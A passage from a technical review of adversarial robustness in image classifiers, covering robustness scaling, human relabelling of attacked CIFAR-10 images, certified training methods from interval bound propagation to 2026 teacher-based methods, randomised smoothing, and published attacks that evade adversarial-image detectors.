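The fitted laws also predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching the estimated human level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors, while the best network in the study took a little over 10²¹ operations. The prediction extends the fitted curve almost a billionfold beyond the largest training run, for one dataset and one family of networks, and a better training method could change the curve. The evidence that progress is slow at the present scale is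 much stronger than the evidence for a ceiling at exactly 90%.

Other studies also found diminishing returns. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that larger networks do not bring proportionate gains in robustness. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that, for networks with provable robustness, each doubling of the training dataset helped less than the one before.

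### When people misread the image too

The ceiling could reflect a limit of neural networks, or some of the attacked images might no longer match their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 labelled the altered images, and the three people then labelled the originals.

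The people correctly labeled about 64% of the altered images on average, roughly 25 points less than for the originals. GPT-4 correctly labeled 44%. Assuming people would correctly label every image that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid because at most one of the four people gave each image the right label, and none did so with high confidence. In 39% of these images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. In those cases, AutoAttack had turned one recognisable object into another while changing no pixel value by more than 8/255. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

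These results are evidence against the assumption that a change of 8/255 always preserves the true class. The failure rate is less certain, because all three people co-wrote the study and CIFAR-10 images are hard to identify even before an attack. The two estimates of 90% may also agree partly by luck. The study counted only images that fooled one network, and an attacker might have made some of the other 7,371 unrecognisable too.

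*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a similar effect. When people at a lecture saw images changed by at most 8/255 and chose from a short list of classes, they picked the attacker's target, such as "road" for a picture of a house. The demonstration was informal, and the short list made agreement easier, but the result supports the finding that attacks on robust models can change what people see.

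### ImageNet

Adversarial training had struggled most on ImageNet, where the claims for logit pairing also failed. Robust accuracy on ImageNet has since risen considerably, though at an L∞ budget of 4/255, a quarter of the one Kannan and colleagues used.

Much of the progress came from vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, and from convolutional networks that borrow ideas from them. Training methods mattered at least as much. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reached 38.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with a transformer called Swin-B. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) cites 47.4% for Swin-B, which later reached 56.2%.

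*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared leading networks under AutoAttack. The networks below were all trained only against L∞ attacks, so the last two columns measure robustness to attacks they were not trained against.

| Network | Type | Clean | L∞, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 76.0% | 55.8% | 44.7% | 21.2% |
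| Swin-B | Transformer | 76.2% | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 78.0% | 58.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 78.9% | 59.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| ViT-H/14 | Transformer | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Convolutional networks and transformers of similar size do about equally well. Wang and colleagues trained the two ViT networks themselves, also using more than a billion captioned images from the web. The largest network has about a billion weights. The most robust ImageNet network in Bunzel's survey of RobustBench has 62.1% robust accuracy, so the leaderboard understates the best published result.

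Wang and colleagues made training on this scale feasible by splitting it into two stages. The first, longer stage used shrunken images and attacks of one or two steps. The second used full-size images and three-step PGD. On a smaller network, the second stage raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 39.3% to 52.5%. Training the largest network took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best, and they estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much.

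Their experiments also show that larger networks need more data. A network with roughly twice as many weights gained only 0.2 points under PGD on ordinary ImageNet, but 2.2 points with about ten times as many images. They saw no levelling off even after 5 billion training samples. This is compatible with the CIFAR-10 law, which also predicts steady gains far below its ceiling.

Training against weak attacks remains risky on ImageNet. In *A Light Recipe*, the largest network, trained with one-step attacks, reached 52.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 51.5% for a medium-sized network. The largest network's accuracy was only 43.8% under AutoAttack. Training it with two-step attacks raised this to 47.6%, as one would expect if one-step training had partly masked the gradients.

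### The price in clean accuracy

Bunzel compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks. With L∞ training, the robust networks were less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of exactly the same architecture, by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages cover only architectures whose ordinary accuracy was known. They include many older networks, and the robust and ordinary networks often had different amounts of training data.

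Two other comparisons control for more of this. With Carmon and colleagues' extra images, ordinary self-training reached 96.4% clean accuracy and robust training reached 89.7%, a gap of 6.7 points. The ordinary network had no robustness. On ImageNet, *A Light Recipe* trained the same transformers both ways and found that robust training lowered clean accuracy by about ten points.

Researchers disagree about whether some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that it can be, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019). In their example, one strong feature gives the right class 95% of the time, and many weak features each carry a little information. Together the weak features are almost always right, so an ordinary classifier relies on them. But an attacker can reverse all the weak features with tiny changes, which are too small to reverse the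 strong one. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this problem can have at most 19% robust accuracy, whereas one that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The proof depends on how the data are arranged. In Carmon and colleagues' model, by contrast, a classifier with very high clean and robust accuracy exists but is hard to find with too few images. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang and colleagues (2022) attributed part of the conflict to the usual definition of robustness, which requires the same output for every perturbation within the budget, even where the correct class probabilities change slightly.

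More data and larger models can raise clean and robust accuracy together. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 87.1% to 93.7% between 2017 and 2024, while robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points. MixedNUTS, a system on RobustBench that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy. Small networks trained without extra data still do much worse. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists an established method at 81.1% clean and 50.1% robust accuracy on a small CIFAR-10 network. Current methods therefore still sacrifice clean accuracy for robustness, but nobody has shown that a limit like the one Tsipras and colleagues proved for their example applies to natural photographs.

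### Attacks that training did not cover

Robustness to L∞ attacks carries over only partly to other norms. For ConvNeXt-B in the table above, accuracy is 55.8% against L∞ attacks, 44.7% against L2 and 21.2% against L1. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that replacing a network's first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutional layers helped more against unseen L1 and L2 attacks than against L∞ attacks.

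Wang and colleagues' large networks do far better in L2 and L1, but image size may explain part of the gain. A fixed L2 or L1 budget allows less change per pixel in a larger image. When the same ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional first stage received 320-pixel images instead of 224-pixel ones, its L2 accuracy rose from 47.0% to 56.2% and its L1 accuracy from 22.2% to 33.8%. Wang and colleagues finished their training on 336-pixel images, so it is fairer to compare their networks with the 320-pixel results, which the networks still beat by about 13 points or more.

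Attacks that change very few pixels reduce accuracy the most. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested a small CIFAR-10 network that has 55.5% accuracy under AutoAttack in L∞. Several attacks that changed only 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels cut its accuracy to 15% or less. Networks trained specifically against such attacks can keep more than 60% accuracy, so the weakness comes from the choice of training attack.

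Training for a larger budget does not remove the problem either. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation*, the accuracy of PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks fell from 47.0% at the smallest of four L∞ budgets to 11.5% at the largest, even though each network was trained for the budget used to test it. Rotations and shifts have received less standard testing, because *RobustBench* set up leaderboards only for L∞, L2 and common corruptions such as blur. L∞ training may not protect against rotations and shifts, since the MNIST network lost accuracy when an attacker first rotated the digits.

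### Whether robust networks sort images as people do

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robust networks sort images as people do, since attacks on these networks can also fool people. It used four ImageNet networks adversarially trained at 4/255, two convolutional and two transformers. For each pair of networks, the researchers searched an image generator for pictures that the two networks confidently put in different classes, such as lion and golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 pictures, with ten people judging each picture.

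Each network's choice matched an individual person's between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with one of the other three networks. The majority choice of the other people matched that person's between 85.0% and 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were fairly clear to people even though the two networks disagreed on every one.

The four scores must average 50%, because when two networks choose opposite classes, exactly one agrees with each person. Each score was also close to 50%, which the design did not guarantee. The most robust network, with 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, agreed with people no more reliably than the least robust, with 42.2%.

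Seventeen other robust networks give a better estimate of the general gap between robust networks and people, because Reznik and colleagues did not use them to make or choose the pictures. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were selected because robust networks disagreed about them, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

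## Certified training after the convex polytope, 2018 to 2026

High accuracy under AutoAttack does not prove that a network is robust, and current verifiers can prove almost nothing about adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore continued to work on certificates separately, building on the polytope training of 2018. The next advance came from a cruder way of bounding a network's outputs. Perturbation budgets below are in L∞ unless stated otherwise.

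### Interval bound propagation

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained networks with interval arithmetic, which had given looser limits than the polytope on both of the networks worked by hand earlier. Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network. Let μ hold the midpoints of a layer's input ranges and r their half-widths. For a linear layer with weights W and biases b,

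μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The outputs lie between μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. Suppose a unit computes 2p − q + 0.5, with p between 0.2 and 0.4 and q between 0.5 and 0.7. Then μ′ = 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.5 and r′ = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the output lies between 0.2 and 0.8. For a ReLU unit, which never falls as its input rises, IBP just applies the function to both limits.

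Gowal and colleagues bounded the margin between two classes at the last layer instead of bounding each logit separately. If the logits are 2h and h, with h between 0 and 1, separate bounds would allow a margin as low as −1. Subtracting the logits first gives a margin of h, which cannot be negative.

The training loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss on worst-case logits, which put the true class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. Training starts with all the weight on the ordinary loss and a budget of zero, then gradually moves half the weight to the worst-case loss and raises the budget to its target. The method did not work well unless the budget rose gradually.

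IBP needs only about two extra passes through the network. For a small MNIST network, one training epoch took 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD training, and two minutes with polytope training using random projections.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP reached 32.0% certified and 49.5% clean accuracy, compared with 21.8% and 28.7% for convex-polytope training. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP reached 92.0% certified accuracy, compared with 73.1% for the polytope-trained networks that Gowal and colleagues built for comparison. Polytope training remained better on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with 53.9% certified accuracy to IBP's 50.0%. IBP also produced the first certificates for ImageNet, on images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, but at 1/255 the network had only 6.1% certified and 16.0% clean accuracy.

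### Why looser bounds train better networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five different bounds. Two build on CROWN, a relative of the polytope method that bounds each unstable unit from below with a line of slope 0 or 1, whichever fits better. CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output. The fifth bound, hBox, uses intervals only for unstable units. The tightness score was measured on an MNIST network trained in the ordinary way, and a higher score means the bound certified more images across a range of perturbation sizes.

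| Bound used in training | Tightness | Continuous | Sensitivity | Certified, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | Yes | Low | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Low | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | No | High | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Polytope | 3.00 | Yes | High | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | High | 70.2% | Out of memory |

Jovanović and colleagues proved that if one bound is always tighter than another, the best possible network for the tighter bound has certified accuracy at least as high as the best for the looser one. The difficulty must therefore be in finding that network by gradient descent, and they proposed two reasons for it.

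The first is that some bounds jump as the weights change. For example, suppose a network computes max(0, x + w) + 1, where w is a weight and the attacker can set x anywhere from −1 to 1. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1. CROWN uses the flat line while w is at most 0 and gets exactly 1. Once w passes 0, it switches to the sloped line, and its lower bound drops to about 0. The gradient on one side of such a jump gives no information about the bound on the other side.

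The polytope bound is continuous but highly sensitive to changes in the weights. It multiplies each unstable unit by u/(u − ℓ), where the unit's upper and lower limits, u and ℓ, depend on the weights of earlier layers. Over several layers, these fractions combine into a ratio of polynomials in the change to the first layer's weights. With two hidden layers of 100 units, the degree can reach 60,000, whereas interval limits are piecewise linear. A loss with so many possible bends can trap gradient descent at a poor solution.

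The table alone is weak support for this account, since CROWN-IBP (R) has both faults and still beat the polytope, which has only one. To isolate the effect of continuity, Jovanović and colleagues widened the intervals before each ReLU layer, either smoothly or with jumps, and made the versions with jumps strictly tighter than the smooth one. With moderate widening on MNIST, the smooth version reached 80.0% certified accuracy and the version with the most jumps reached 57.0%. With twice the widening, the figures were 73.4% and 11.3%. However, a version with few jumps did slightly better than the smooth one, so a small amount of discontinuity does little harm.

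A second explanation is that interval training pushes a network into a form for which interval bounds are tight. After Gowal and colleagues' training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, intervals alone certified 31.6% of images and an exact solver certified 32.0%. At 2/255 the difference was larger, 44.1% against 50.0%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites later work showing that interval training tightens the bounds in this way and that training without intervals does not.

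This makes the network less accurate. In the earlier example, the network with margin 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) was robust, but intervals gave the margin a lower limit of −0.5. Interval training penalises such a pair of units even when they are useful and safe.

### The relaxation barrier and branch-and-bound

Tighter bounds do help in verifying a finished network. Wong and Kolter's quick backward pass finds a valid solution to their linear program, but usually not the best one. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that the best solution limits how tight the bounds can be for a family of methods that enclose each layer's non-linear step separately, including methods that work on the dual problem. They then computed that solution by solving linear programs to bound every hidden unit, which took more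 than 22 years of processor time on a cluster.

The figures below are for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, at a budget of 0.1.

| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Certified, exact solver | Certified, best triangle solution | Certified, backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.1% | 65.6% | 38.4% | 28.7% |
| Polytope | 86.6% | 85.6% | 82.8% | 81.7% |

For the PGD-trained network, the best solution closed only a small part of the gap between the backward pass and the attack. The exact solver certified far more images, even though it ran out of time on some. Salman and colleagues called this limit a barrier, but noted that it need not hinder training, since a network can learn to suit a loose bound.

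The triangle is the tightest convex shape that can be built using only the weighted sum entering a unit. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) got past this limit with a tighter shape based on the separate values in that sum.

Branch-and-bound verifiers first compute a quick bound. If it fails to certify the image, they split the problem in two, with one unstable unit on in one half and off in the other. That unit is exactly linear in each half, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. The verifier then bounds both halves and splits any half it still can't certify. One split at x = 0 is enough to certify the second hand-worked network, since its two units cancel in both halves.

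α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier of this kind, bounds many of these subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor. It tunes the slope of each unit's lower line (α) and uses further multipliers (β) to make the bound respect the splits. In the worst case the number of subproblems still doubles with each unstable unit. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, allowed a similar verifier ten minutes per image on the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images. It certified 1.2% of them for a PGD-trained network at 2/255 and none at 8/255. For networks of the same design with certified training, it certified 64.4% and 35.8%.

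### Mixing an attack with a bound

Once branch-and-bound could do the final check, the bound used in training no longer had to be valid, as long as it led to a network that was accurate and easy to verify. PGD training underestimates the worst-case loss and IBP overestimates it, so researchers began to combine them.

CROWN-IBP was an earlier step that mixed two bounds, starting from the tighter one and moving towards plain intervals during training. MTL-IBP is the simplest mixture of an attack and a bound:

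loss = (1 − α) · L(Z(x′), y) + α · L(Ẑ(x), y)

Here x′ is the image that PGD finds, Z(x′) its logits, and Ẑ(x) the worst-case logits from IBP. Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives IBP training.

For the network with margin 1.5 − |x|, the strongest attack reduces the margin to 0.5, for a loss of 0.47, while the interval bound of −0.5 gives a loss of 0.97. The mixed loss is 0.72 with α = 0.5 and 0.48 with α = 0.01, which is close to the true worst case. For other images and weights, the mixed loss may fall below the true worst case, so a verifier must check the network before it can be certified, even if the training loss is low.

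The best α depends strongly on the budget. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma used 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. When Melis and colleagues lowered the coefficient of a similar loss on Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack kept rising. Certified accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply once the network became too hard to verify.

Other methods combine attacks and IBP differently. SABR runs an attack, then applies IBP to a small box around the result instead of the whole allowed region. TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, so that IBP's overestimate of the worst-case loss partly cancels the attack's underestimate. STAPS applies TAPS within SABR's small box.

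The two newest methods add a teacher, a network of the same design that has already been adversarially trained. De Palma's CC-Dist also trains the new network to match the teacher's last hidden layer. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack term of MTL-IBP with a penalty for the difference between the new network's class probabilities on the attacked image and the teacher's on the clean one.

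### Certified accuracy from 2018 to 2026

Comparing these methods using results from their own papers is unreliable because training schedules, tuning and verifiers differ. To address this, *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) trained them all in one code library, with the same seven-layer convolutional network and the same verifier. It also corrected errors in earlier code's handling of batch normalisation. The table lists its CIFAR-10 results, marked "re-tuned", between the original 2018 figures and those for the two 2026 methods. EDAC is an improved form of adversarial training.

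| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polytope, 2018 | 68.3% | Not reported | 53.9% | 28.7% | Not reported | 21.8% |
| IBP, 2018 | 70.2% | 54.9% | 50.0% | 49.5% | 34.8% | 32.0% |
| IBP, re-tuned | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| CROWN-IBP, re-tuned | 67.6% | 57.3% | 57.1% | 48.3% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
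| SABR, re-tuned | 77.9% | 65.6% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 36.1% | 35.3% |
| STAPS, re-tuned | 77.1% | 66.1% | 64.2% | 51.5% | 35.5% | 35.1% |
| MTL-IBP, re-tuned | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |
| CC-Dist, 2026 | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.5% |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| PGD training, re-tuned | 88.7% | 72.4% | About 0% | 78.7% | 35.9% | About 0% |
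| EDAC, re-tuned | 89.2% | 72.4% | About 0% | 79.0% | 42.5% | About 0% |

The attacks were PGD for the 2018 IBP network, PGD plus the verifier's search for the re-tuned certified networks, and AutoAttack for the rest. The zeros mean the verifier certified none of the first ten images within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

At 2/255, MTL-IBP, which uses a mixed loss, beat equally well-tuned IBP by 8.4 points of certified accuracy and 11.3 points of clean accuracy. At 8/255, the mixed losses improved clean accuracy by up to 6.6 points but hardly changed certified accuracy, which has stayed between 35% and 36%. AD-CERT's half-point lead over re-tuned IBP is no larger than the uncertainty De Palma reports from repeated runs at that budget. Researchers in this area also commonly tune their settings on the test images, which makes such small differences even less meaningful.

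The ranking of the two 2026 methods is also uncertain. When Melis and colleagues trained both in the same setting at 2/255, AD-CERT had 65.2% certified accuracy and CC-Dist had 59.8%. But De Palma's own CC-Dist networks averaged 64.4% over six runs, and Melis and colleagues accept that more tuning might narrow the gap.

### The remaining gap to adversarial training

With the same network and no extra images, AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255 is about seven points below PGD training's accuracy under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is 9.5 points lower. At 8/255, its certified accuracy is within 0.1 points of PGD training's accuracy under attack but trails EDAC by almost seven points, and its clean accuracy is 25 points below PGD training's.

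At a perturbation radius of 8/255, AD-CERT's network has 36.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the verifier certifies 35.8%. Its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, so better verification could raise the certified accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points.

The gap is far larger against the best adversarially trained network, which has 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images. That network is much bigger and was trained on 300 million generated images, so only part of the gap comes from requiring a proof of robustness.

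On MNIST, certified training has caught up with adversarial training. At a budget of 0.3, AD-CERT has 94.0% certified accuracy, slightly more than the 93.8% that PGD training keeps under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy is still low on harder datasets, even at a budget of 1/255. AD-CERT certifies 28.2% of Tiny ImageNet images, and CC-Dist averages 14.1% on downscaled ImageNet, up from IBP's 6.1% in 2018.

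### Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing

SortNet, which does not use ReLU units, has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in these comparisons, 40.4%. Its design ensures that no logit can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. If the true class leads by more than 2ε, no attack within the budget can change the prediction, so no separate verifier is needed. At 2/255 SortNet reaches only 56.9%, well below the ReLU networks trained with a mixture of attack and bound. *LipNeXt* (2026) uses such limits on a network's rate of change to certify models with billions of weights, but reports that further scaling raised clean accuracy and lowered certified accuracy.

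Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier, one that adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the network's most common answer. The standard noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, no change with an L2 length below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this radius is 1.16. Because p is estimated from samples, the certificate holds only with high probability, and testers usually allow a 0.1% chance of error per image. The method works with large networks because it uses only their outputs, but it needs many runs per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) used up to 100,000 samples in tests on small devices. The L2 guarantee is also weak when converted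 to L∞. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to 1.74, so a certified L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees safety only up to about 2.3/255 in L∞.

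## Detection of adversarial images, 2018 to 2026

A detector that rejects every image without a certificate has a provable guarantee, but most detectors proposed since 2017 have none. Like the ten that Carlini and Wagner evaded in 2017, they look for a measurable difference between attacked and natural images, so an attacker who can remove that difference evades them.

### Copying the logits of a real image

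Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proposed one such detector in *The Odds are Odd* (2019). They assumed that random noise disturbs the logits of an adversarial example more than those of a natural image. If the network assigns image x to class y, the detector measures how much of that class's lead over another class i disappears when it adds noise δ:

score = (Z(x)ᵧ − Z(x)ᵢ) − average over δ of (Z(x + δ)ᵧ − Z(x + δ)ᵢ)

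It rejects the image if the score for any class i exceeds a threshold. The figures below are invented to show how different attacks would score against a threshold of 2.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD example | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| C&W example, κ = 0 | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 |
| Example with copied logits | 4 | 3 | 1 |

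PGD keeps raising the loss, so it makes the network far more confident than it is on natural images. The C&W attack stops just past the class boundary, where a little noise changes the prediction. Roth and colleagues also tried PGD with EOT, which makes adversarial examples resist noise but still leaves the network overconfident.

Tramèr and colleagues avoided both faults by matching the logits of a real image. They picked a natural image xₜ from another class and used PGD to minimise the squared distance between its logits and those of the altered image, ‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖₂². Roth and colleagues had reported that their detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The new attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the examples. A version of the detector that tried ten kinds of noise caught 10%, because a defender who runs more tests must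 loosen each one to keep the false positive rate fixed. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the logit-matching loss over the noise, the detector caught none of the examples.

An attacker can also match an image's features at an inner layer to those of another image, which requires little knowledge of how a detector computes its score. This attack may be less effective against an adversarially trained classifier, because adversarial training makes it hard to match one image's logits to another's. Tramèr and colleagues did not test a detector combined with adversarial training.

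### A detector with two opposing tests

In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images: Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, Yu and colleagues proposed a detector that applies two tests. It rejects an image if Gaussian noise changes the network's predictions too much, which suggests that the image is near a class boundary. It also rejects an image if an attack needs too many steps to change its class, which suggests that the image is too far from a boundary. They expected adversarial examples to fail at least one test.

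Tramèr and colleagues suggested feature matching as a possible attack here, but used something simpler. They ran 100 steps of PGD to get a high-confidence adversarial example x′, then searched along the straight line between it and the original image:

αx′ + (1 − α)x, with α between 0 and 1

If a point on the line resisted noise but was too far from the boundary, a binary search moved it closer, and if it was too close, the search moved it back. If a point failed both tests, the attack restarted with a new x′. Under the original threat model, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples.

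Yu and colleagues' own PGD attack succeeded only 8.5% of the time at a budget of 0.1 with cross-entropy, but 32% of the time with a loss based on the difference between logits. Tramèr and colleagues traced this unusually large gap to the code, which left out the sign operation that gives every PGD step in L∞ the same size. The cross-entropy gradient can shrink to 10⁻⁵ or less when a network is confident, so the attack hardly changed the image. The detector used the same code to count steps, which made the count a poor measure of distance from the boundary.

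### Orthogonal projected gradient descent

To fool a classifier and a detector together, an attacker usually minimises the classifier's loss plus λ times the detector's score. The right λ is hard to find, and the best value may change during the attack. If λ is too large, the attack can use its whole perturbation budget to keep lowering the detector's score while the classifier still labels the image correctly. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) call this perturbation waste in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*.

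Their first remedy, selective PGD, needs no λ. Each step follows the classifier's gradient if the image does not yet have the target label, and the detector's gradient if it does. But the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step may undo the last. Orthogonal PGD therefore removes the conflicting part. If u is the gradient the attacker wants to follow and v is the other one, the attack follows

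u − (u·v / ‖v‖²) v

Suppose the classifier's loss has gradient u = (3, 1) and the detector's score has gradient v = (−1, 1). A small step of −0.1u lowers the loss by about 1.0 but raises the detector's score by 0.2. The formula gives (2, 2), which is perpendicular to v. A step of −0.1 times this vector lowers the loss by about 0.8 and leaves the score unchanged, as long as both functions are roughly linear.

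Bryniarski and colleagues tested the attacks on four detectors that nobody had broken:

- The honeypot defence trains hidden weaknesses into the classifier, so that gradient attacks drift towards them and leave a recognisable pattern in the network.
- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) trains a second network on the classifier's inner activations.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier with a second one that sees a transformed version of the image.
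- The steganalysis detector looks for disturbed relations between neighbouring pixels, as one would when searching for a hidden message.

The table shows how often targeted attacks fooled both networks when the detector rejected 5% of legitimate images. The steganalysis results are for ImageNet, and the others are for CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Originally reported, L∞ 0.01 | Selective, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.031 |
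|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| DLA | At most 13% | 83.0% | 37.4% | 100% |
| SID | At most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | Not tested | 98.8% | 100% |

At the larger budget, orthogonal PGD succeeded between 62% and 98% of the time even when the detector was set to reject half of all legitimate images. The DLA row shows that the orthogonal version is not always the stronger one. The steganalysis result is less direct than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector, replacing its original classifier with a small neural network. They warned against applying their attack to new defences without adapting it, though it has since become a common test for detectors.

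### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that rejecting an attacked image is closer in difficulty to labelling it correctly than it seems. A detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it accepts and correctly labels x, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. By his theorem, such a detector can be converted into a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust on x at distance ε/2.

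The new classifier runs the detector on the image it receives. If the detector accepts it, the classifier uses that image's label. Otherwise, the classifier searches the images within ε/2 of the received one until it finds one the detector accepts, and uses that image's label instead.

This works because the detector accepts no wrongly labelled image within distance ε of the original image x. The attacker moves x by at most ε/2, and the search covers only images within ε/2 of the altered image. All of these images are within ε of x, so the search cannot find one that the detector accepts with a wrong label. The search area also includes x itself, which the detector accepts, so there is at least one accepted image to find.

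A one-dimensional example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose ε is 2 and a picture of a cat is at 0. The detector accepts points up to 0.3 as cats, rejects those from 0.3 to 2, and accepts points beyond 2 as dogs. If the attacker moves the picture to 1, a search within a distance of 1 covers 0 to 2, and the only accepted points it finds are cats. If the attacker could move the picture to 1.5, the search would reach 2.5 and might find a dog. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

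Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any other image within ε/2 of it. Wong and Kolter's rejection of uncertified images is a practical version of this. The detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

### Checking a detector's claim against known records

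Tramèr used the theorem to compare detectors with classifiers, whose robustness is much better established. If a detector achieves 90% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 must also exist. When Tramèr was writing, the best classifier trained without extra data had about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255.

Most papers report a detector's error rates separately, but adding them up gives a lower bound on its robust accuracy. A detector by Raghuram and colleagues had 5% clean error on CIFAR-10, rejected up to 20% of legitimate images, and missed up to 19% of adaptive attacks at an L2 budget of 4.0. Its robust accuracy should therefore be at least 100 − 5 − 20 − 19 = 56%. This implies that a classifier can reach 56% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2.0, where the best known classifier had 10%.

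Tramèr did the same for 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than any known at the time. The table includes several detectors discussed above.

| Detector | Dataset | Detector's budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best known classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
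| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
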